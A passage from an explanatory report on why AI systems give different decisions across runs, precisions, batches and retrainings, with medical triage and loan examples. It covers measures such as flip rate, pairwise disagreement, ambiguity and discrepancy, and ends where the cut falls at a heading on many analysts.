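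Changing only the number format a model uses can change its output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models and prompts on the same hardware in BF16 and in FP16. Between 49% and 100% of the outputs differed, depending on the model and the task. Repeated runs within each format were identical, so repeating a run in one format would not have revealed the problem. Du and colleagues warn that an auditor may fail to reproduce a logged case on a machine that uses the other format.

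### How one token changes the rest

In greedy decoding, a rounding error changes the text only if it changes which token is most probable. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two runs on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the software wrote "know". In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Rounding had moved the probability of "know" by about three percentage points.

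Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so once two runs choose different tokens, they no longer have the same input. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The full 1,000-token answers included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

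Such a switch is more likely in a longer answer. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of switching, a 10-token answer would change about 1% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 63% of the time. This is a particular problem for reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer.

However, the text can change without changing the decision. Du and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model write short programs in both formats. Only 26.2% of the programs matched token for token, but 97.6% gave the same result on the benchmark's tests. But on school mathematics problems, 19% of the same model's final answers switched between right and wrong. A tester should therefore compare the diagnosis code or the payment decision rather than the wording around it.

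An output is most likely to change between runs when two options are nearly tied. Fu and colleagues ran questions alongside randomly chosen others on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. They suggest that one run with recorded probabilities may be enough to estimate how vulnerable an output is. If so, a tester could use the probabilities to find the claims on which "pay" and "refuse" are almost equally likely, and use most of the repeated runs on those. Fu and colleagues studied token probabilities, so the tester would still have to check how often the decisions change, including in clinical tasks.

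### Twelve configurations of the same model

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the computing set-up affects accuracy. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, on five mathematics and programming benchmarks. Each model ran at temperature 0 under 12 configurations, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests processed together). The researchers repeated all the tests in each number format.

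The accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied most on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. Its standard deviation across the 12 configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and 0 in FP32. In the six configurations that used A100 GPUs, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems in BF16, and always 13 in FP32. A buyer comparing two products on a single BF16 run of each could easily mistake this variation for a real difference between the products.

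AIME'24 also makes the effect look unusually large, because each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points, even though the model produced more than one text for 99.6% of the problems across the 12 configurations. FP16 did not always reduce the variation in scores. The other reasoning model's standard deviation on AIME'24 was 4.60 points in BF16 and 6.00 in FP16.

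FP32 was much more stable. Its standard deviation in accuracy was at most 0.8 points on every benchmark, but on the hardest programming set, between 24% and 30% of the reasoning models' outputs still differed somewhere. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500 in FP32, the paper reports that 2.2% of outputs differed in the main text and 5.8% in an appendix. The order of addition still varies in FP32, but the differences between groupings are much smaller, so they rarely change a token.

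Running entirely in FP32 takes twice as much memory as BF16 for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Yuan and colleagues propose a method called LayerCast that reduces this memory use. It stores the weights in BF16, converts each set to FP32 just before using it, and does the calculation in FP32. Rounding the stored weights doesn't affect repeatability, because the rounded weights are the same on every run. Repeatability depends on the precision of the sums, and FP32 divides each gap between BF16 numbers into about 65,000 smaller ones. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, the model solved 13 AIME'24 problems in each of the six A100 configurations.

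### The other requests in the batch

A server handles many users' requests together in batches because this uses the chip more efficiently. Thinking Machines Lab identifies changes in batch size as the main reason hosted models give different answers at temperature 0.

The usual explanation had been that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results in that order. He tested this by multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, and got exactly the same result every time. He explains that the calculations a language model performs to produce text normally contain no step whose order depends on which core finishes first. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give exactly the same answers.

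The set of requests a server handles changes from moment to moment. Suppose the server has to add 1,000 numbers for each request. When many requests arrive together, each core can take one request and add its numbers in sequence. When only one request arrives, this would leave most of the cores idle, so the software may split the 1,000 numbers into four groups of 250, add each group on a separate core, and then combine the four subtotals. The different grouping changes the rounding, so the result depends on how busy the server was, which the user cannot see or control.

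The remedy is to write kernels that group the numbers the same way for every batch size. In the example, the software would always use groups of 256, making three full groups and one of 232. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the remedy and 42 seconds after the team improved one kernel.

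He presents his account partly as a correction of the usual explanation, which attributes the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads. The passage he quotes to illustrate that explanation also appears in Yuan and colleagues' paper. If He is right, that part of their explanation is wrong for ordinary text generation. But their measurements don't depend on it, because they deliberately varied the batch size and the hardware, and either can change the grouping without any unpredictable timing. The two accounts are compatible, since batch size and hardware determine whether two runs add the numbers in the same order, and the number format determines how far apart the results are if they don't.

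Batch-invariant kernels give identical results while the hardware and software stay the same, so a bank that wants to repeat a test on its own server needs them. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may still give a different answer. An auditor with a different machine therefore needs FP32, which makes a change of token less likely even when the hardware changes, though it can't rule one out.

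### What repeatable serving costs

Developers have since built on both ideas. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for the open-source serving program SGLang, based on the Thinking Machines kernels. HEAL, a method from Zhu and colleagues, is meant to make high-precision calculation faster. It splits each number in a multiplication into a 16-bit value and a 16-bit remainder, so that the chip can still use its fast 16-bit circuits. Du and colleagues tested a method that recalculates only the model's final step in FP32, and only when the two leading tokens are almost tied, which happened in about 1% of steps.

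| Method | Reported cost | What can still change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines Lab) | 62% more time in the improved version | A different GPU or software version |
| Full FP32 | Twice the time and memory of BF16 (Yuan and colleagues); 4.2 to 13.1 times the time per token (Zhu and colleagues) | Occasional near-ties |
| LayerCast (Yuan and colleagues) | 34% less memory than full FP32, but still FP32 arithmetic | Occasional near-ties |
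| HEAL (Zhu and colleagues) | 70% to 120% more time per token | Errors large enough to change a near-tied answer |
| Selective FP32 (Du and colleagues) | Under 4% more time | Most of the original causes; no benefit in batches of 8 or more |

These figures come from different models and chips, so they do not show which method is cheapest for a particular buyer. The selective method is also much weaker than the others. It raised the share of outputs that were identical in BF16 and FP16 by 12 to 36 percentage points, depending on the GPU and the task. A busy server would normally use batches too large for it to help.

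Zhu and colleagues argue that most users don't need bit-identical results. On multiple-choice medical questions, small numerical errors almost never changed the model's choice, but above a certain threshold the number of changed answers rose sharply. Keeping errors below that threshold would be enough to keep decisions stable. This is reasonable for everyday use, although the threshold has to be measured for each model, and the decision may still change when two options are nearly tied.

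Whether the extra computing time is acceptable depends on the volume. A hospital that codes a few hundred records a day could probably manage with double the computing time, while a company serving millions of users would have to buy many more chips. An organisation that used the repeatable mode for testing and the faster one in production would be testing a different configuration from the one that makes the decisions.

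### The case against forcing identical outputs

Joshi and colleagues oppose making identical outputs the standard goal. They argue that a language model defines a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and that a single greedy answer hides that range. In their experiments, models that seemed reliable on a standard prompt often failed when the researchers reworded or reordered it, and single-run tests underestimated how often harmful outputs occurred. Forcing one answer also rules out methods that improve accuracy by generating several solutions and voting on them.

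The objection to testing at temperature 0 is strongest for a system that samples in use. If such a system has a 1% chance of recommending a dangerous dose for a particular patient, a test at temperature 0 may never reveal it, while 300 sampled runs have a 95% chance of revealing it at least once. If a system always gives the same answer to a case, the tester has to vary the wording or details to find out how easily the answer changes.

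Variation from batching is a poor way to study a model's uncertainty. In the Feynman test, the split of 992 to 8 reflects how rounding errors fell on one server during one experiment. The model might have assigned the two continuations almost equal probabilities. Joshi and colleagues also distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise. They accept that identical outputs are valuable for debugging and some audits, but they prefer to keep the proportions of different answers the same across machines and batches, which also requires controlling the noise.

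The two sides are closer than the title of *Stochastic CHAOS* suggests, because a tester can remove the numerical noise and then sample on purpose, with recorded seeds. Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend either using FP32 for a single greedy run or sampling many times and reporting the average with error bars.

Mandl and colleagues propose letting runs vary but controlling which results the organisation accepts. Before the run, the organisation defines the properties that matter and the conditions a result must meet. A result takes effect only if it passes this fixed check. In software development, their main example, two differently written programs may both be acceptable if they pass the same tests. The approach transfers less well to decisions about people. An insurer might check that a recommendation cites a real policy clause and the correct amount, but an approval and a refusal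 of the same claim could both pass. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that two runs may produce different acceptable results, and suggest comparing several runs or adding human review where the stakes are high.

### What to fix before testing

The checklist follows the order in which a tester should exclude the causes.

| Cause | Organisation that runs its own model | Customer of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
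| Sampling | Set the temperature to 0, or fix the temperature and the seed | Do the same where the supplier offers these settings |
| Model version | Keep the exact weights | Choose a dated version if there is one, and watch the fingerprint; cannot prevent an unannounced change |
| Prompt and settings | Freeze the instructions, date, retrieved documents, length limit and rule for extracting the answer | Do the same; cannot fix any instructions the supplier adds |
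| Tools | Replay stored replies | Do the same, except for tools that the supplier runs |
| Hardware and serving software | Fix the type and number of GPUs and every software version | Cannot fix |
| Number format | Use one format throughout, preferably FP32 if the budget allows | Cannot fix, and may not be able to find out |
| Other requests | Use batch-invariant kernels, or run one request at a time | Cannot fix unless the supplier offers a repeatable mode |

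A customer of a hosted model can measure the remaining variation by running the same input repeatedly. The customer should spread these runs across different days and times of day, because 100 requests sent within a minute may all meet similar server conditions. The customer should also store each output at the time of the decision, since a later run may not reproduce it.

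## Measuring how often a decision changes between runs

To judge the whole system, a tester needs to run a set of cases repeatedly under the configuration that the organisation will use, because running one claim twenty times shows only whether the decision on that claim is stable. The tester should first keep every case the same, so that any change comes from the system, and then reword or reorder the cases. If the wording changed from the start, the tester couldn't tell whether a changed decision was due to the new wording or would have happened anyway.

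### Deciding what counts as a change

The tester needs a rule, before the first run, for when two outputs are the same decision. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested 14 commercial services, each a language model reached through a particular provider. Every service received the same 70 prompts five times on each of two days. Each prompt contained one requirement and public documents about a blood glucose meter. The model had to answer "satisfied", "not satisfied" or "cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence.

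Within one day, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on Microsoft's Azure service produced more than one text for all 70 prompts, but its answer changed on only 18. A tester who compared the full text would have counted every prompt as unstable. Comparing only the answers, however, can miss changes in the evidence. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's own service, changed its answer on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23. If experts will check the quoted evidence, the tester should count changes in it separately.

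Twelve of the 14 services changed at least one answer. Two of them did so only between the two days, so a one-day test would have missed their changes. Ordinary sampling probably explains much of the variation, since eight services rejected the request for temperature 0 and four ignored it. It can't explain all of it, because Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0 and still changed its answer on four prompts through one provider, though on none through another. Suzuki works for a company and built a competing system that gave identical outputs. The study did not measure which answers were correct.

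The checking can also vary between runs. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 222 clinical questions to 14 models three times and had another language model judge whether the quoted guidelines supported each claim. GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.3% in the first round and 68.8% in the second. Part of that difference may come from the judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an average flip rate of about 14% for two machine judges.

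### Flip rate and its alternatives

If a triage system rates the same patient "urgent" in nine runs out of ten and "routine" in the other, researchers can express this inconsistency in several ways.

| Measure | Calculation for this patient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Did the decision change at least once? | Yes, so the patient counts as one flipped case |
| Agreement with the most frequent answer | 9 of 10 runs | 90% |
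| Pairwise disagreement | 9 of the 45 possible pairs of runs | 20% |
| Difference from the first run | 1 of the 9 later runs, or all 9 if "routine" came first | 11% or 100% |

*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a test of systems that recommend actions for students, uses "flip rate" to mean how often a decision differs from the one in the first run. A published flip rate means little without its definition and the number of runs.

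The flip rate rises with the number of runs because each extra run gives a case another chance to change. A case that gets the less common decision in 10% of runs will appear unstable 18% of the time in a test with two runs, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Its expected pairwise disagreement is 18% for any number of runs. Pairwise disagreement is therefore better for comparing studies, while the flip rate is more useful to a hospital that wants a list of its unstable cases. The two measures can differ widely, as with GPT-6 Luna on Azure, where the flip rate was 26% over five runs but two runs of the same prompt disagreed 13.7% of the time.

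### How many runs and how many cases

For the case with a 10% chance of the less common decision, the probability that ten runs all give the usual one is 0.9^10, or 35%. Ten runs would therefore miss the instability about a third of the time. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it needs 29 runs, because 0.9^29 is just under 5%. (This is the 3/n rule again, applied to runs instead of cases.)

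Few organisations can run every case 29 times, so most repeat runs should go to near-ties. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the model Jev graded each written answer five times, giving a probability that it met a criterion. About 3% of its verdicts on chemistry answers changed at least once, and all of these had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

Repeated runs do much less to improve an estimate of accuracy. Suppose a system gets 80% of 50 cases right on average. The variance of a right-or-wrong score is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Some of this comes from differences between cases, because some are harder than others, and the rest comes from changes between runs of the same case. If these parts are 0.10 and 0.06, the standard error after K runs of each case follows from a formula in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*:

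standard error = √((0.10 + 0.06/K) / 50)

The standard error is 0.057 after one run and 0.046 after ten, so the 95% confidence interval narrows only from 69–91% to 71–89%. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave a standard error of 0.045, because the tester would still have only 50 cases. Running 500 different cases once each would take the same computing time as running 50 cases ten times, but would reduce the standard error to 0.018. The tester would then have to establish the correct answers for all 500 cases, which often costs more than the computing. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce the variance, since this may only turn variation between runs into variation between cases, which extra runs cannot reduce.

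The same figures show why the tester still needs repeats. A within-case variance of 0.06 means that if the system is run twice, one run will be right and the other wrong on 12% of cases, on average. A single run cannot identify those cases, and the average score may hardly change between runs. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), a system based on GPT-5.6 Sol answered clinical questions in five runs. The standard deviation of its overall score was at most 0.4 points, but roughly 8% to 10% of the individual question scores differed between any two runs. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), Jev's accuracy varied by only four questions out of 1,273 over three runs, but its answers to 24 questions were not the same in all three.

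Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the related mistake of using the spread between runs as the only margin of error. In the 50-case example, average scores from repeated runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.035. A tester who reported only that figure would leave out the larger source of uncertainty, the choice of cases.

Repeated runs help more when a buyer compares two systems on the same cases. Differences in difficulty between cases then largely cancel out, so changes between runs make up more of the remaining uncertainty. Wang estimates that if a tester treats the results of two models as unrelated, and both have about 50% accuracy on a set of 164 programming problems, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points,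 and also averaging repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

### Repeated orders for the same patient

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested language models working as agents, which carry out actions through other software. These agents read patient records and then order tests, drugs or referrals. The researchers ran 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system, five times with each of two small models at each of two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs. Preliminary runs at temperature 0 gave identical outputs on the same computer, so the later variation came from sampling and not from rounding or server load.

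The researchers had to decide when two orders were the same. Two referrals with the same procedure code order the same thing, even if one is labelled "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and the other "Orthopedic surgery referral". For one model at the lower temperature, counting such differences in labels as clinical would have raised the number of tasks with a clinical difference from none to 10 out of 21. The address an order is sent to in the record system can matter, however. When the researchers sent the same order to two addresses on the actual server software, one accepted it and the other rejected it.

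At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, placed at least one order in 43 of the 50 tasks. The other seven are excluded because counting them would make the agent look more stable than it was when it acted. Its orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks, and two runs of the same task disagreed 78% of the time. In 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs but not in others, and in 28 the medical code, recorded value, drug or dose changed. At a temperature of 0.05, its orders differed in 11 of 21 tasks. The smaller model's orders (Qwen3 4B) differed in 3 of 20 tasks at the lower temperature and 10 of 20 at the higher one, but never in their clinical content.

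In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, the benchmark marked every run as a fail even though the orders differed, so a pass-or-fail score hid much of the variation. But Llama passed only 18% of its runs at this temperature, and no agent in the study changed the clinical content of its order on a task where it passed every run. The experiment shows that weak agents fail in different ways from one run to the next, though not how often a stronger agent would replace a correct order with a wrong one.

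### Ten runs of a triage system

In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) studied telephone triage, in which a nurse decides how urgently a caller needs care. They ran 50 written scenarios ten times with each of four methods, all based on GPT-5.2, and compared the results across five levels of urgency. The first method only asked the model for a recommendation, the second let it search the web first, and the third gave it the text of a relevant nursing guideline. In the fourth, the full ALLMTS system, the model answered the guideline's yes-or-no questions one by one, and a fixed rule turned the first "yes", starting from the most urgent level, into a recommendation.

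| Method | Average accuracy | Agreement with most frequent answer | Flip rate over ten runs | Right on all ten runs | Wrong on all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 96.6% | 97.4% | 6% | 47 | 0 |
| Guideline text | 91.8% | 97.0% | 12% | 43 | 1 |
| Model alone | 65.8% | 94.6% | 20% | 28 | 12 |
| Web search | 70.6% | 92.2% | 26% | 28 | 9 |

The model alone gave its most frequent answer to a scenario almost 95% of the time, but was right only 66% of the time. The 20% flip rate came entirely from ten scenarios that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. It must therefore have given the same wrong answer all ten times on each of the 12 scenarios that it always got wrong.

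The low flip rate of ALLMTS is encouraging, but it was measured on only 50 scenarios, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 16%. The test also favoured ALLMTS, because the publisher of the guidelines wrote the scenarios to test specific guideline questions. On two sets of cases from other researchers, its accuracy was 41% and 58%, though clinical experts thought many of those cases lacked the detail needed to decide them using the guidelines.

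### Rewording the case

Once a tester knows how often decisions change on identical inputs, the next step is to alter the cases in ways that should not matter. The altered versions need repeated runs too. *JevOut* (2026) reports additions of natural-sounding context that moved Jev from the right answer to a chosen wrong one. For 100 of these successes, the researchers ran the original and the altered case ten more times each. In 94 of them, the original gave the right answer at least eight times and the altered version gave the chosen wrong answer at least eight times. Variation between runs can therefore explain only a few of the changes. (The 94% isn't an estimate of how many cases are vulnerable, since the researchers retested only cases that had already changed.)

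In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether models respond to wording that physicians ignore. They used GPT-4o to rewrite medical cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or making the description more emotional or more hesitant. Five models and a panel of ten physicians then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, and needed a test or referral. Three physicians judged each version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The majority view on the original version served as the correct answer.

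Because a rewrite may accidentally change something medically important, the researchers repeated the analysis on only those cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. Averaged over the four kinds of rewriting, accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points for MedGemma, 3.5 for Llama 3.3, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5 and 14.2 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points. Each model's answer was the majority of three runs, so random changes between runs are unlikely to explain the larger drops.

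The comparison with physicians is weaker than it looks, because the researchers kept only cases on which the physicians' majority had not changed, which was bound to make the physicians look stable. The models' drops in accuracy are better evidence, though they may understate the number of changed decisions, since a case that goes from wrong to right cancels out one that goes from right to wrong. Gourabathina and colleagues also accept that unchanged yes-or-no advice does not prove that two versions are medically equivalent. All five models are well behind current ones, so newer systems may not show drops of the same size.

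### Comparing models with clinicians

Clinicians also disagree, so a system that sometimes changes its advice may still be more consistent than the staff who now do the work. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 137 physicians who had taken part in a 2017 survey. The survey described two patients and asked physicians to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to discuss each of about a dozen services, such as cancer screening or advice on smoking. For longer visits, the median standard deviation of the ratings was about 0.4 for the models and 0.8 for the physicians. For shorter visits, it was about 0.5 for the models and between 1.3 and 1.4 for the physicians.

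The models varied less than the physicians, but the two figures measure different things. The physicians' figure is the spread among 137 people with different training and habits. Each model's figure is the spread among 137 conversations in which the researchers told the same model to answer as a physician of a given age, sex and experience. The closest human equivalent of a repeated run would be one physician judging the same case twice. This is hard to arrange because, as Wang points out, people remember their earlier thoughts, but a hospital could approximate it by disguising some cases and presenting them again weeks later.

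Variation between clinicians is still the right comparison if a patient's treatment now depends on who is on duty and the hospital wants to reduce that luck. The hospital should then give the same cases to the system and to the clinicians who do the job, and calculate pairwise disagreement between the system's runs and between the clinicians. It's the wrong comparison when a rule determines the answer, as with a drug dose based on body weight or a claimant's legal entitlement to a benefit. If two officers reach different answers under such a rule, at least one has made a mistake, and their disagreement doesn't justify a similar rate of disagreement in software.

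Low variation may also mean that a model makes the same mistake every time. In cases where the physicians were divided about whether to raise diet, exercise or weight, 38% of them rated the subject as likely to come up, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians. Avnat and colleagues regard lifestyle advice as a valuable service that physicians already neglect. Almost all patients of a single model would have missed advice that some of the physicians would have given.

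### Voting over several runs

An organisation can make decisions more stable by running each case several times and taking the most common answer. Suppose the system gives the right answer to a case in 70% of runs. The majority of five independent runs will be right 84% of the time, and two such votes will disagree 27% of the time, compared with 42% for two single runs. But if the system is right in only 30% of runs, the majority will be right just 16% of the time. Voting makes the decision more stable in that case too, but by making the wrong answer more common. Similarly, averaging a numerical risk score over ten runs reduces the random part of the error to about a third, but does not correct a constant error, such as a score that is always ten points too low.

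In the triage study, voting could have raised the accuracy of the model alone from 66% to at most 76%, and only if the right answer had been the most frequent in all ten unstable scenarios. In the 12 scenarios that the model always got wrong, the vote would have been unanimous. A triage service could instead send cases to a nurse when runs disagree. The nurse would then have seen the ten unstable scenarios but none of the 12 consistently wrong ones, which the service could find only by checking the recommendations against correct answers.

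## Why rebuilding the model or repeating the analysis gives different decisions

Repeated runs show how much the decisions of one fixed model vary. But organisations also rebuild their models, for example to add a year of new records. The new model may decide some cases differently from the old one, even if each model always gives the same output for the same input. Similarly, two analysts who evaluate a system from the same data may reach different conclusions.

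### Underspecification

Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so changing only the random seed produces a different network. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which are cases set aside from the same source as the training data. The held-out test then gives the developer no reason to prefer one of these models over another, although they may behave differently on other data.

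One of their experiments used a model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina. The researchers made ten copies that differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training. They tested the copies on 3,712 images from the usual sources and 287 from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between copies on the new camera's images, and the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that bought the new camera could therefore get quite different risk estimates depending on which copy it had, and the ordinary test results would not have shown this.

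In the same paper, accuracy across 50 retrained networks had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones.

Later work has narrowed the claim. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on a standard set of small photographs, changing only the seed. The best and worst differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set, but almost entirely by luck. When he split the test set in two, the quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02% better than average on the second. Retraining many times and keeping the version with the highest test score would therefore have brought almost no improvement. Jordan found exceptions when training was unstable and when the test data differed from the training data. The second exception agrees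 with the retina experiment, so a hospital with a new camera has to use images from that camera to test the particular copy it plans to use.

Networks that are equally good on average can still disagree about individual cases. Jordan's test set included one photograph that 36% of the networks classified correctly and the rest misclassified. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on health records (*Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, 2022). Retraining the models on identical data left their overall scores stable but significantly changed the results for individual patients.

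Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, compared neural networks with logistic regression, an older method that calculates risk from a weighted sum of the inputs. They trained each type of model 100 times and tested it on 10,000 cases. On simulated data with 5,000 training cases, every type averaged between 74.0% and 74.1% accuracy. But the neural networks' predictions for individuals were much less stable, especially near the treatment threshold. Changing only the random seed could move a person's predicted risk about as much as collecting a new training set. Miller and Blume conclude that when two methods are equally accurate, the buyer should prefer the one that gives individuals more stable results.

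### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Logistic regression with a standard fitting method gives the same model every time on the same data, but other models of the same kind may be almost as accurate. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposes two measures of how much predictions depend on which of these models is used. Both compare a chosen model with others whose accuracy is within a set tolerance, such as one percentage point. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one of these other models gives a different prediction from the chosen one. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the organisation switched to one of them.

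Suppose a bank has ten loan applicants and three models, each of which is wrong about two people.

| Model | Applicants it gets wrong | Applicants on whom it disagrees with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | none |
| B | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| C | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |

All three models are 80% accurate. If the bank has chosen A, switching to either B or C would change four of the ten decisions, so the discrepancy is 40%. Six applicants would get a different decision under at least one of those models, so the ambiguity is 60%.

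Discrepancy is limited because when two models disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree on more cases than the total number of errors they make. If the chosen model has an error rate R and the tolerance is ε, the limit is 2R + ε, which in the example is 2 × 20% + 0, or 40%. Ambiguity can go higher because each additional model may be wrong about different people. Adding one model that is wrong about applicants 7 and 8 and another that is wrong about 9 and 10 would raise the ambiguity to 100% and leave the discrepancy at 40%.

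Marx and colleagues applied the measures to a public dataset on criminal defendants, which the news organisation ProPublica compiled to study COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending. With a tolerance of 1%, the discrepancy was over 17% and the ambiguity was 44%. The ambiguity figure covers everyone whose prediction would change under at least one linear model within the tolerance. Retraining produces only some of the possible models, so 44% of predictions wouldn't necessarily change the next time someone rebuilt the model. Repeated retraining gives a better estimate of how many people the choice of model is likely to affect.

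The figures also depend on how the tester defines "nearly equal". *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that both measures vary considerably with the score on which the models have to match, such as AUC or calibration. In predictions of rearrest, the ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. One possible reason for such a gap is that a group with few records has less influence on which models fit the data.

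### Whether such decisions are arbitrary

If two models are equally accurate but only one would give an applicant a loan, the bank cannot use accuracy to justify a refusal. The refusal depends on which model the bank chose, or even on a random seed, and neither has anything to do with the applicant. Marx and colleagues argue that people in this position should have a say in choosing the model and be able to contest its decision.

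One reply is that every cut-off has close cases. A student who fails an exam by one mark might have passed with different questions, and most people accept this as an unavoidable part of exams. Miller and Blume's results partly support this reply, since the neural networks' decisions changed most often near the threshold.

But a single model's score may not show that a case is close. In the invented hospital, the alert threshold was a 4.8% risk. A score of 9% seems well above it, but if retraining could give the same patient anything from 3% to 9%, the alert depends on the random seed. The reply is also weaker if the close cases mostly involve one ethnic group, as they may have in the rearrest data.

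One remedy is an ensemble, which combines several models by averaging their scores or taking a vote. In the bank's example, a majority vote of A, B and C would be right about all ten applicants, though only because no two models are wrong about the same person. Real models trained on the same records share many of their errors. Averaging 25 models cuts the random variation between retrainings to a fifth, but it takes 25 times as much computing to train the models and to score each case. That is still little computing for a small risk score, but a lot for a large language model.

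The organisation could instead abstain, leaving a case to a person whenever the models disagree. In the example, the bank's staff would decide six of the ten applications. With the COMPAS data, sending every ambiguous case to staff would leave them to decide 44% of all cases. The staff may also disagree with one another, so abstention helps only if they have better information than the models or more time to look into each case.

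Disclosure is the cheapest remedy for the organisation. Marx and colleagues want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy as they do error rates, although their exact method for measuring them works only for linear models. Disclosure alone doesn't change any decisions and leaves applicants to contest them, which the nH Predict case suggests few would do.

### Data leakage

A rebuilt model may also do worse than the original because the original's test overstated its performance. The usual cause is data leakage, in which information from the test cases enters the training and inflates the test score. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) uses the term more broadly, to include inputs that would not be available in practice, such as a patient's blood pressure drugs when predicting high blood pressure, and test sets that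 don't represent the cases the claim is about.

Their survey collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together had found leakage in 294 papers. Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gave a total of 329, and by May 2024 Princeton University's running list of the same name had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. Some of the changes are corrections. For example, the preprint counted all 62 papers in a review of radiology research, while the running list counts 16. Kapoor and Narayanan describe their total as a lower bound because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. It can't be turned into a rate for science as a whole because they did not draw a systematic sample.

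To find out how much leakage matters, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed studies that predict civil wars. They found 12 papers with complete code and data. Four claimed that complex machine learning did much better than logistic regression, and all four contained leakage. The other eight had no such errors. In one of the four, missing values had been filled in using the training and test data together, which let information about the test cases into the training data. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the other, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

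In hospital data, leakage often comes from when staff record information. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical Outcomes*, trained models to predict deaths in hospital using only the diagnosis codes used for billing. Their logistic regression model had an AUC of 0.976, which would be excellent for a model in use on a ward. But hospitals finalise these codes after the patient has left or died, so a model on a ward would not have them in time. The strongest predictors included "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care". Of 92 published models that predicted events during the same hospital stay, 37 used such codes. The study did not measure how much the codes had inflated each result, and some of the codes record chronic illnesses that doctors would already have known about. Ramadan and colleagues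 recommend that developers first choose the moment of prediction, then use only data that the system had stored by then.

### Many analysts, one dataset

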